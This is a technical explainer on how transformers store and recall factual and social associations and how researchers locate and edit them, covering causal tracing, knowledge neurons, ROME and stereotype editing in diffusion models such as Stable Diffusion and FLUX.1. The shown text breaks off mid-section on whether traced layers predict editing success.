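# Locating and editing learned associations in transformers, from language models to diffusion models

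## Associations, attention and how text steers an image

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models and most current image generators. They learn associations from very large collections of text and captioned images. An association is a link that leads a model to supply something the prompt did not state, and it can be a fact or a stereotype. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find where a network stores a given association and to rewrite it by changing a small share of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of retraining the whole network.

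Language models and image generators both add details that their prompts don't contain. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model continues with "Paris". Given "a photo of a CEO", an image generator almost always produces a man. In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) found women in only 4 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, made for that prompt.

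In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a factual association as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). To test whether a model has the fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation and check whether it produces the object.

The second case is a social association, which links a role or a group of people to a trait. Unlike a question about the tower, a question about the gender of an unnamed CEO has no right answer, and no single picture of a male CEO is false. People object to the proportion of pictures that show men.

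In an image generator, both sorts of association can show up as implicit assumptions, which are visual details the generator fills in when the prompt leaves them open. For example, it makes roses red and skies blue by default, but it will produce blue roses if the prompt asks for them. Orgad and colleagues treat social bias as another case of implicit assumption. Images usually have to show some details that text can leave out, such as a CEO's gender.

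### Inside a transformer block

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector then passes through a stack of blocks. GPT-3, for instance, has 96 of them. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, token *i* leaves block *l* with the vector

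$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + m_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)}$$

Here *m* is the feed-forward layer's contribution and *a* is attention's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If all has gone well, "Paris" comes out on top.

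*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the final vector is a sum, the score for "Paris" splits into one contribution from each layer plus one from the original token. A researcher can replace a single term and see how the answer changes. The terms aren't fully independent, because each layer takes its input from the residual stream, so changing an early term also changes what later layers compute.

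Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model takes the dot product of one token's query with every available key, then divides by the square root of the key's dimension to keep the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens information comes from, and values determine what that information is. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two roles are separable, which will matter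 again for images. Each layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. In GPT-style models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the vector for the last word, "in", initially contains no information about the tower and can receive it only through attention.

The feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP, processes each token on its own. Leaving out some small terms, Ferrando and colleagues write it as

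$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$$

The first matrix turns the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The nonlinear function *g* then transforms each number separately (the simplest version sets negative numbers to zero), and the second matrix converts the result back to the original length. This layer has no direct access to the other tokens, so at the word "Tower" it can use "Eiffel" only if an attention layer has already brought that information over.

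### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model has two main parts, a text encoder and a denoiser. The text encoder is a language model that turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has its own attention layers, which mix information between tokens, so in "a pack of blue roses" the vector for "roses" already carries some information about "blue".

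The generator then generates random noise. In Stable Diffusion, this noise is a latent, a compressed grid smaller than the grid of pixels in the final image. This approach goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The denoiser takes the noisy latent and the prompt's vectors, predicts the noise, and removes some of it. It repeats this many times, and then a decoder turns the clean latent into an image. Most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which runs each step both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the text more closely. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 predict a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but the loop is much the same.

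The random start matters for measurement because two random seeds give drastically different pictures for the same prompt, as Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) note in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. An implicit assumption therefore shows up as a frequency across many pictures, and a single picture is very little evidence of it. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues generated 24 images per test prompt.

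How does the text get into the picture? In Stable Diffusion's earlier versions the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent in stages and then expands it again, and the text enters through cross-attention. This is ordinary attention with the roles divided: the image positions supply the queries, and the prompt supplies the keys and values. For a prompt with token vectors *c*, each cross-attention layer computes

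$$K = W_K c, \qquad V = W_V c$$

$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

Here *m* is the length of a key, and Q is computed from the half-finished image. M is the attention map, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of token *j* at image position *i*. The output O gives each position an average of the tokens' values, weighted by M, and the denoiser uses O as it continues.

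Hertz and colleagues demonstrated this division of labour by generating a picture from the prompt "lemon cake" and saving its attention maps. They then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake and reused the saved maps with the new prompt's values. The cake changed but the composition stayed the same. When they reused only the random seed, the new picture had a quite different structure. So the maps largely determine where things go, and the values determine much of how they look.

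In the first line of the formulas, K and V depend only on the text, not on the half-finished image, the random seed or the step number. $W_V$ therefore produces the same output for the word "CEO" at every step of every image generated from the same prompt. This makes $W_K$ and $W_V$ attractive places to edit. They are also small, holding 2.2 percent of the denoiser's parameters across the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. TIME, the editing method of Orgad and colleagues, changes exactly these matrices.

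The association between CEOs and men may not come from $W_K$ and $W_V$, though. The text encoder might already have put it in *c*, or the denoiser's image layers might tend to complete any half-formed face above a suit and tie as a man's. The formulas show that text reaches the image through $W_K$ and $W_V$, which makes them a convenient place to edit, but they don't show where the stereotype comes from.

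### When text and image share one attention

Many newer generators have dropped the gate. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image all use a diffusion transformer with joint attention, according to *TIDE* (2026), a paper on image resolution in these models. The design comes from *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3. The model puts text tokens (T) and image tokens (I) in one long sequence and runs a single attention over all of them:

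$$Q = [Q_T; Q_I], \quad K = [K_T; K_I], \quad V = [V_T; V_I]$$

The semicolon means that one list follows the other. Image tokens still attend to text tokens, but text tokens now also attend to image tokens. The prompt's vectors stay fixed in a U-Net while the image forms, but with joint attention they change from block to block, as *HeadRouter* (2024), a paper on editing images with joint-attention models, points out. By the middle of the network, the keys and values for "CEO" depend partly on the image so far, and therefore on the seed and the denoising step.

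Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, found signs that the image's influence on the text contributes to stereotypes. In Stable Diffusion 3, they followed the text vectors of prompts that named a job but no gender or race. Early in generation, those vectors moved closer to the vectors from a prompt that spelled out the stereotype than to those from a prompt that spelled out its opposite. When they intervened on the image tokens only, the text vectors shifted back. This is decent evidence that the image influences the text, since the drift alone could have come from the text tokens acting on one another.

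FLUX.1 poses a further problem for edits meant to affect only text processing. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) explains that the model has two kinds of blocks. Dual-stream blocks have separate projection matrices for text and image, but single-stream blocks use one set for both, so editing $W_V$ there also changes how the model handles the image.

Models with the new architecture still show the stereotypes. Chen and colleagues scored gender balance over 100 occupations on a scale where 1 means an even split and 0 means that only one gender appears. Unedited FLUX.1-dev scored 0.084 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.113. With two groups, the score is twice the share of the rarer one, so the rarer gender made up about 4 percent of the people in FLUX.1-dev's pictures and 6 percent in Stable Diffusion 3's.

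### What counts as a successful edit

Suppose someone edits an image generator so that "a dog" gives a green dog. Orgad and colleagues judge such an edit by three criteria taken from work on language models. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt it was made for, here "a dog". Generality is whether it extends to related prompts, so "a puppy" and "a chihuahua" should also come out green. Specificity is whether it leaves other prompts alone, so "a cat" and "a wolf" should not come out green. To score an edit, they had CLIP classify the images for each prompt as, say, "a puppy" or "a green puppy", and counted how many got the intended label.

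A high efficacy score is easy to get and means little by itself. Specificity is easy to mismeasure because the result depends on which prompts the tester picks as the ones that should not change. Meng and colleagues found this when they rewrote facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, by plain fine-tuning, or a little extra training on the new fact. On facts picked more or less at random, accuracy fell only from 24.2 percent to 23.2 percent. They then tested neighbouring subjects that shared the old answer and should have kept it. The model preferred the true answer over the newly inserted one in 78.1 percent of those cases before the edit, but in only 40.4 percent afterwards.

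When an edit targets a stereotype, it isn't obvious what else should change. Orgad and colleagues found that an edit to make half of the software developers in generated images women also changed the images of CEOs, and they called it debatable whether that is desirable. I don't think a formula can settle this, because it depends on what the person making the edit wanted.

### Storage, control and spread

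It is easy to confuse where a model stores an association with where someone can control it, or with whether an edit to it spreads correctly to everything it should affect. An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

Being able to change a fact by editing a layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For 652 facts, they used causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt and restores one internal state at a time to see what brings the answer back. They then edited the same facts at various layers and tested what predicted success. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8 percent. Many of the facts seemed to be stored well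 outside the layers where editing worked best.

The residual stream makes this less surprising. Because every layer adds to the same running vector, a large enough change at one layer can plausibly outweigh what the others contribute. A layer where an intervention changes the output is a control point, whether or not the association is stored there. For example, Chen and colleagues' method adds a vector to the image tokens at a few layers during generation, which makes the people in the pictures far more evenly mixed. The method changes no weights, so the model still has whatever associations it had stored.

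Whether an edit generalizes is a separate question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model that knows a fact has linked two internal concepts, not just two strings of words. If they are right, a good edit should carry over to new wordings of the fact and to its simple consequences. This sometimes happens. After Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also treated the tower as being in Rome when the prompt was about travelling there from Berlin or what to see nearby.

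But the same researchers found that their edits work in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two separate edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested the same editing method on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. Scores were much lower when the test reversed the fact or swapped in a synonym than when it repeated the edited prompt. The paper interprets this to mean that the edit changes little beyond a link between particular tokens. A stereotype edit could fail in the same way, with women appearing for "a photo of a CEO" but men still appearing for "the head of a large company".

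## How language models store and recall facts

A language model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" because its training text mentioned the tower and Paris together many times, and training left some trace of this in its weights. It has no lookup table of facts. Counting the mentions is easier than finding the trace, so it is a good starting point.

### How often a fact has to appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from two trivia datasets and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. The count is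 a crude measure of how many documents are relevant. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30 percent of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that mentions of a fact in the training text cause the model to recall it.

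Frequency also seems to affect the form a fact takes inside the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation they fitted one matrix *W* and one vector *b* so that

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

where *s* is the subject's vector in a middle layer and *o* is the final vector from which the model produces its answer. If one such map works for every musician, the model handles the whole relation in a uniform way. To test a map, they used it to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar instead of the trumpet, and recorded how often changes of this kind worked.

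The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects had occurred together in the training text, and at 0.74 with the model's accuracy on the relation. Maps worked almost perfectly once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, and about 2,000 times for GPT-J. Whether those occurrences came early or late in training made no difference. OLMo-7B could recall some facts after far fewer occurrences. It could name a star's constellation 84 percent of the time, although the two names had occurred together only about 21 times on average and the linear map worked in only 44 percent of cases.

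Merullo and colleagues excluded social associations. They note that models associate pilots with men, but that "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Their thresholds therefore don't apply to stereotypes.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The best-known account of where the trace sits concerns the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the layer's formula. The first matrix is a stack of vectors $k_i$ and the second is an equally tall stack of vectors $v_i$. Leaving out a small constant term, the layer's output for a token's vector *x* is

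$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $k_i$ is a key and $v_i$ is its value. The layer takes the dot product of *x* with every key, and *f* sets negative results to zero. The better a key matches *x*, the more of its value the layer adds to the residual stream. A key that doesn't match adds nothing. Attention uses keys and values in a similar way but computes them from each prompt, whereas these are weights that stay fixed after training. Researchers often call each key-value pair a neuron and the number $f(x \cdot k_i)$ its activation.

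To find out what the keys match, they randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They fed the model every beginning of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 13 matched text that stops partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. The lower layers mostly matched wording, and the upper layers matched more topics. The students found at least one pattern for every key, but this probably overstates the result a little, because people asked to find a pattern usually find one.

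To read a value, they multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, and took the highest-scoring word. If the key responds to a pattern and the value promotes whatever follows it, that word should be the next word in the training sentence that best matches the key. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5 percent in higher layers. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so the values clearly carry some information about the next word, but most neurons failed the test.

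A single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word differed from every individual neuron's top word. A layer's output usually combines hundreds of small contributions, so it is unlikely that most facts have a neuron to themselves.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single feed-forward layer can store a set of subject–relation–answer triples without error. The construction gives every possible subject–answer pair three keys of its own. When the input is the sum of the subject's vector and the relation's vector, the right answer scores 4 and every other answer scores 1. The same layer can also recover the subject from the relation and the answer, so feed-forward layers don't inherently limit recall to one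 direction.

This design is very inefficient, since it would need 300,000 keys for 1,000 subjects and 100 answers. Trained models are more efficient. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies reporting that, as the number of facts increases, the number of parameters these models need grows no faster than theory requires. The proof also assumes that one vector already combines the subject and the relation. In a real model, attention has to combine them first.

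### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to pin particular facts on particular neurons. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

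Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and *P* is the probability of the correct answer. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability responded at each step. A neuron gets a high score if raising its activation makes "Dublin" much more likely.

A neuron can also score well because it helps with the grammar of one particular sentence. The researchers therefore used several wordings of each fact, nearly nine per relation on average, and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative than the count. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average,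 while two facts with different relations shared almost none.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by just 1.5 percent. The researchers also tried rewriting facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

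The scoring method finds neurons that affect the model's answer, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* argues that these neurons don't hold knowledge. The paper applied the same method to grammar, using sentences in which the model has to choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and it worked just as well. It identified the same BERT neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Switching that neuron off also made other plural words, such as "several" and "various", less likely, along with "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but mostly appears beside plural nouns. The paper concludes that the neurons hold patterns of word use, which depend on how often words appear together as much as on grammar or fact.

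These interventions also rarely changed the model's choice. Editing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2 percent of its decisions. For facts, the paper cites success rates of 1.66 to 47.86 percent from earlier work, depending on the model and test set.

The grammar result shows that the method picks out whatever helps to predict a word, which could still include a fact about Ireland. The low success rates are the bigger problem, because they suggest that a handful of neurons contributes to an answer that the rest of the network largely determines. The dispute over the word "knowledge" matters less for stereotypes, because a link between "CEO" and "he" would still be a stereotype even if it were only a pattern of word use, as it may well be.

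Researchers also disagree about whether a neuron is the right unit to study. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for studying features instead, which are directions in a model's vectors that can draw on many neurons. To find features, researchers often train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends the older approach of studying neurons, as its title indicates.

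### From subject to answer in three steps

None of this explains how a fact reaches the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict the next word. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model must produce "Apple" from the vector of the last word, "by". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the route in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

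Their main method was to block attention from one position to another. They set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They did this over several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), because information blocked in one layer could otherwise pass through in the next.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the drop for the subject is unrelated to facts, because GPT-style models do badly whenever the last token can't attend to the first one, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When the first token was left unblocked,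 the drop for the subject was at most 40 percent, but blocking the relation words still had its peak effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject.

From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps.

**The early layers add associations to the subject's vector.** The researchers converted the vector at the subject's last token into words, using the same projection that the model applies to its final vector. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For many subjects, they then measured the share of the vector's top 50 words that also appeared in a set of words collected from Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, the average of the subject's original token vectors scored only about 4 percent, so the model must add most of these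 associations as it runs.

Feed-forward layers add most of this information. When the researchers cancelled the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, the share fell by about 88 percent. Cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30 percent. The subject's vector has no information about the question at this stage, at least when the subject comes first in the prompt, because its tokens can't attend to later words. The model gathers information about Beats Music in general, including who owns it.

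In the lower and middle layers, attention carries information from the relation words "is owned by" to the last token. These words need little processing beforehand. Replacing their vectors with versions from much earlier layers disrupted the later steps less than doing the same to the subject's vectors.

**Attention picks out the attribute.** In the upper layers, the last token attends to the enriched subject and extracts the attribute the prompt asks for. The researchers checked whether the top word in each attention layer's contribution to the last token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer matched for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for the feed-forward layers. Attention selects the answer from many candidates in the subject's vector, where it ranked about 1,000th among all words on average, compared with first in the attention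 layer's output.

Reading a middle layer's vector with the final layer's projection gives only an approximation, which is less accurate in early layers. But the cancelling and cutting experiments support the same account as the word lists, which makes that account fairly convincing for these two models.

The weakest part of the three-step account is the small role it gives the relation, which mostly serves to query information the subject already contains. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the relation brings associations of its own. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts, corrupting only the words of the relation. In GPT-2 XL, restoring states at the relation's last token recovered 2.23 percentage points of probability on average, while restoring them at any other position recovered no more than 0.06. However, the relation's last token was also the last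 token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, which makes the contrast less striking.

Their other result is stronger. They listed 200 typical answers for each relation and checked how many appeared among the last token's top words. The share rose until layer 36 of 48, and blocking feed-forward layers reduced it far more than blocking attention. For "Marco Reus is a citizen of", this would mean that countries become common among the last token's top words while football terms become common among those of the footballer's token, so that both tokens support the answer.

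Editing methods such as ROME change what the model retrieves at the subject's token, where the relation usually hasn't yet affected the computation. Liu and colleagues report that after a ROME edit changed Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gave British answers to unrelated questions about him, such as who his wife is.

### Attention heads that hold facts

In the usual account, attention moves information and feed-forward weights store it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case of this kind of recall, in which the weights connecting a "Michael Jordan" feature to other features directly encode the facts about him.

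Geva and colleagues found that heads can hold facts as well. An attention head multiplies whatever it reads by its value matrix and then by an output matrix. Write the product of the two as $W_{VO}$, and let *E* have one column for each word in the vocabulary. Then

$$G = E^\top W_{VO}\, E$$

is a table with a row and a column for every word. The row for "iPod" lists how strongly the head promotes each possible output word when it attends to "iPod". The table depends only on the weights and involves no prompt at all.

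In one head of GPT-2 XL, the top entries for "iPod" included "Apple". Among the cases where attention extracted the answer, 30.2 percent in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J had the answer in some head's top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and the most active heads contained hundreds of mappings. In the remaining cases, the fact may come from the enriched subject, or from a head whose table misses it because real inputs differ from plain word vectors.

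Some of the mappings in these heads are generalizations rather than facts. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", "Hiro" to "Japanese", and the name ending "oglu" to "Turkish". If a model uses that head to give the nationality of a man called Sven, the answer may well be right, but it is based on what is typical of people with that name, as a stereotype is. A factual test can't distinguish such an answer from a recalled fact when the typical answer is also the true one.

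More recent work supports a large role for attention in recall, though not always as the place where facts are stored. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify which relation a sentence expresses from a model's internal state just before it names the second entity. With five relations to choose from, the separate outputs of the attention heads gave about 91 percent accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, against 87 percent for the full attention state. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the classifier was given only what the heads had taken from the first entity's last token. Much of the information about the relation must therefore come from other words, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. But a classifier can use information that the model doesn't use, so these results don't show how the model finds its answer.

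Some attention heads that seem to recall facts may only be suppressing copying from the prompt. When a prompt contains a false answer, a model can either copy it or give the true one, and earlier research had identified heads that promote the true one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that these heads probably suppress copying in general, whether the statement in the prompt is true or false. Suppressing a false answer can lead the model to give the true one even if these heads do not help recall it.

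Nearly all the evidence so far comes from BERT and GPT-style models, some of them now quite old. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, focusing on the subject's last token. They first used causal tracing, corrupting the subject and testing which layers could restore the answer. In GPT and LLaMA models, early feed-forward layers restored most of it. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers accounted for much of the recovery.

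In a second test, the researchers restored a state in full but kept the most important layers of one kind corrupted. The results conflicted with those of the first test. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping the attention layers corrupted removed only 8 percent of the recovery, while keeping the feed-forward layers corrupted removed 84 percent. The researchers suggest that information can bypass a damaged attention layer, so they ran a third test that blocked five consecutive layers completely. Blocking early attention layers in Qwen sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's predictions. There were still exceptions, as LLaMA 3.2 3B behaved like Qwen and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

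Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers, but their tests can't quite establish this. Many names span several tokens, and attention has to combine "Beats" and "Music" before any later layer can recognise the company. Blocking early attention would therefore damage recall even if the feed-forward layers stored every fact. Choe and colleagues also recommend targeting attention more than feed-forward layers when editing Qwen models. This may be right, but it needs its own test, because Hase and colleagues found that in GPT-J the apparent location of a fact hardly predicts where an edit will succeed.

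## Finding the layers that carry a fact

Researchers usually look for a fact's location with causal tracing. The tracing results mentioned so far are based on a procedure that Meng and colleagues developed for GPT models. They adapted it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that earlier researchers had used to study gender bias in language models.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

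Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The procedure runs the model in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual. The researchers save its hidden state, which is the running vector in the residual stream, for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model mostly loses track of what the subject is.
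3. In the restored run, they add noise again but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point normally.

They repeat the restored run for every token and layer. A prompt of seven tokens in a 48-layer model has 336 states to test.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect of a state is the part of the damage that restoring it repairs:

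$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In one example from Hase and colleagues, adding noise to "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 percent to 0.1 percent, a total effect of 92.2 percentage points. If restoring some state raised the probability to 50 percent, that state's indirect effect would be 49.9 points.

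A restored state contains everything the model has computed for that token up to that layer. If restoring the state has a large indirect effect, the state carries enough information to recover the answer, but an earlier layer may have added that information.

### Results in GPT models

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, so the average total effect was about 18.6 percentage points.

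Restoring the hidden state had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

To separate the effects of feed-forward and attention layers, they restored only what one kind of layer had added to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, while attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

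They then restored a clean state at the subject's token while freezing the feed-forward layers there at their corrupted values. If those layers do the recalling, restoring a clean state before them should no longer help. As predicted, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers produced no such pattern. This is better evidence for the feed-forward layers than the size of their indirect effect alone, because it shows that the effect of the early states depends on them.

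GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar results, although attention in the first few layers had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. Some individual facts were exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall a subject's properties and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that a model could store a given fact equally well in any of the middle layers. If so, the average peak at layer 15 is weak evidence of where a particular fact is stored.

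### How much the picture depends on the method

The peak becomes much less distinct if researchers replace the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak hardly stood out and was two to five times lower across window sizes.

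"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" suggests that noise may disrupt the model's normal workings by giving it inputs unlike anything in its training. The paper doesn't call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. It also reports that restoring several layers together makes an effect look more concentrated than restoring each layer separately and adding up the results.

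Another problem with restoring states is that it tests only whether a state is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends also putting a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the state is necessary. If a model has two copies of a fact, restoring either one could be enough to recover the answer, even though corrupting just one could leave the answer unchanged.

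Rewording the prompt can also move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three sentences in GPT-2 XL that all placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Their peaks were at layers 12, 16 and 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle peaked at layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing one wording may not be a reliable way to choose a single layer to edit.

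### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their average traces to choose which layer to edit with ROME, their method for rewriting a fact by changing one matrix in one feed-forward layer. ROME works well, and Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing was a reason. If it was, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates in that layer than for facts it locates elsewhere.

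Hase and colleagues took the 652 facts from CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built, and edited each one in GPT-J at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

Here $o_{\text{false}}$ is the new, false answer. The score is 1 if the edit raises the probability of that answer to 1, and 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged. To measure the tracing effect, they restored five feed-forward layers at a time and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back, using the token with the largest effect. They then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score from the edited layer, the tracing effect, or both.

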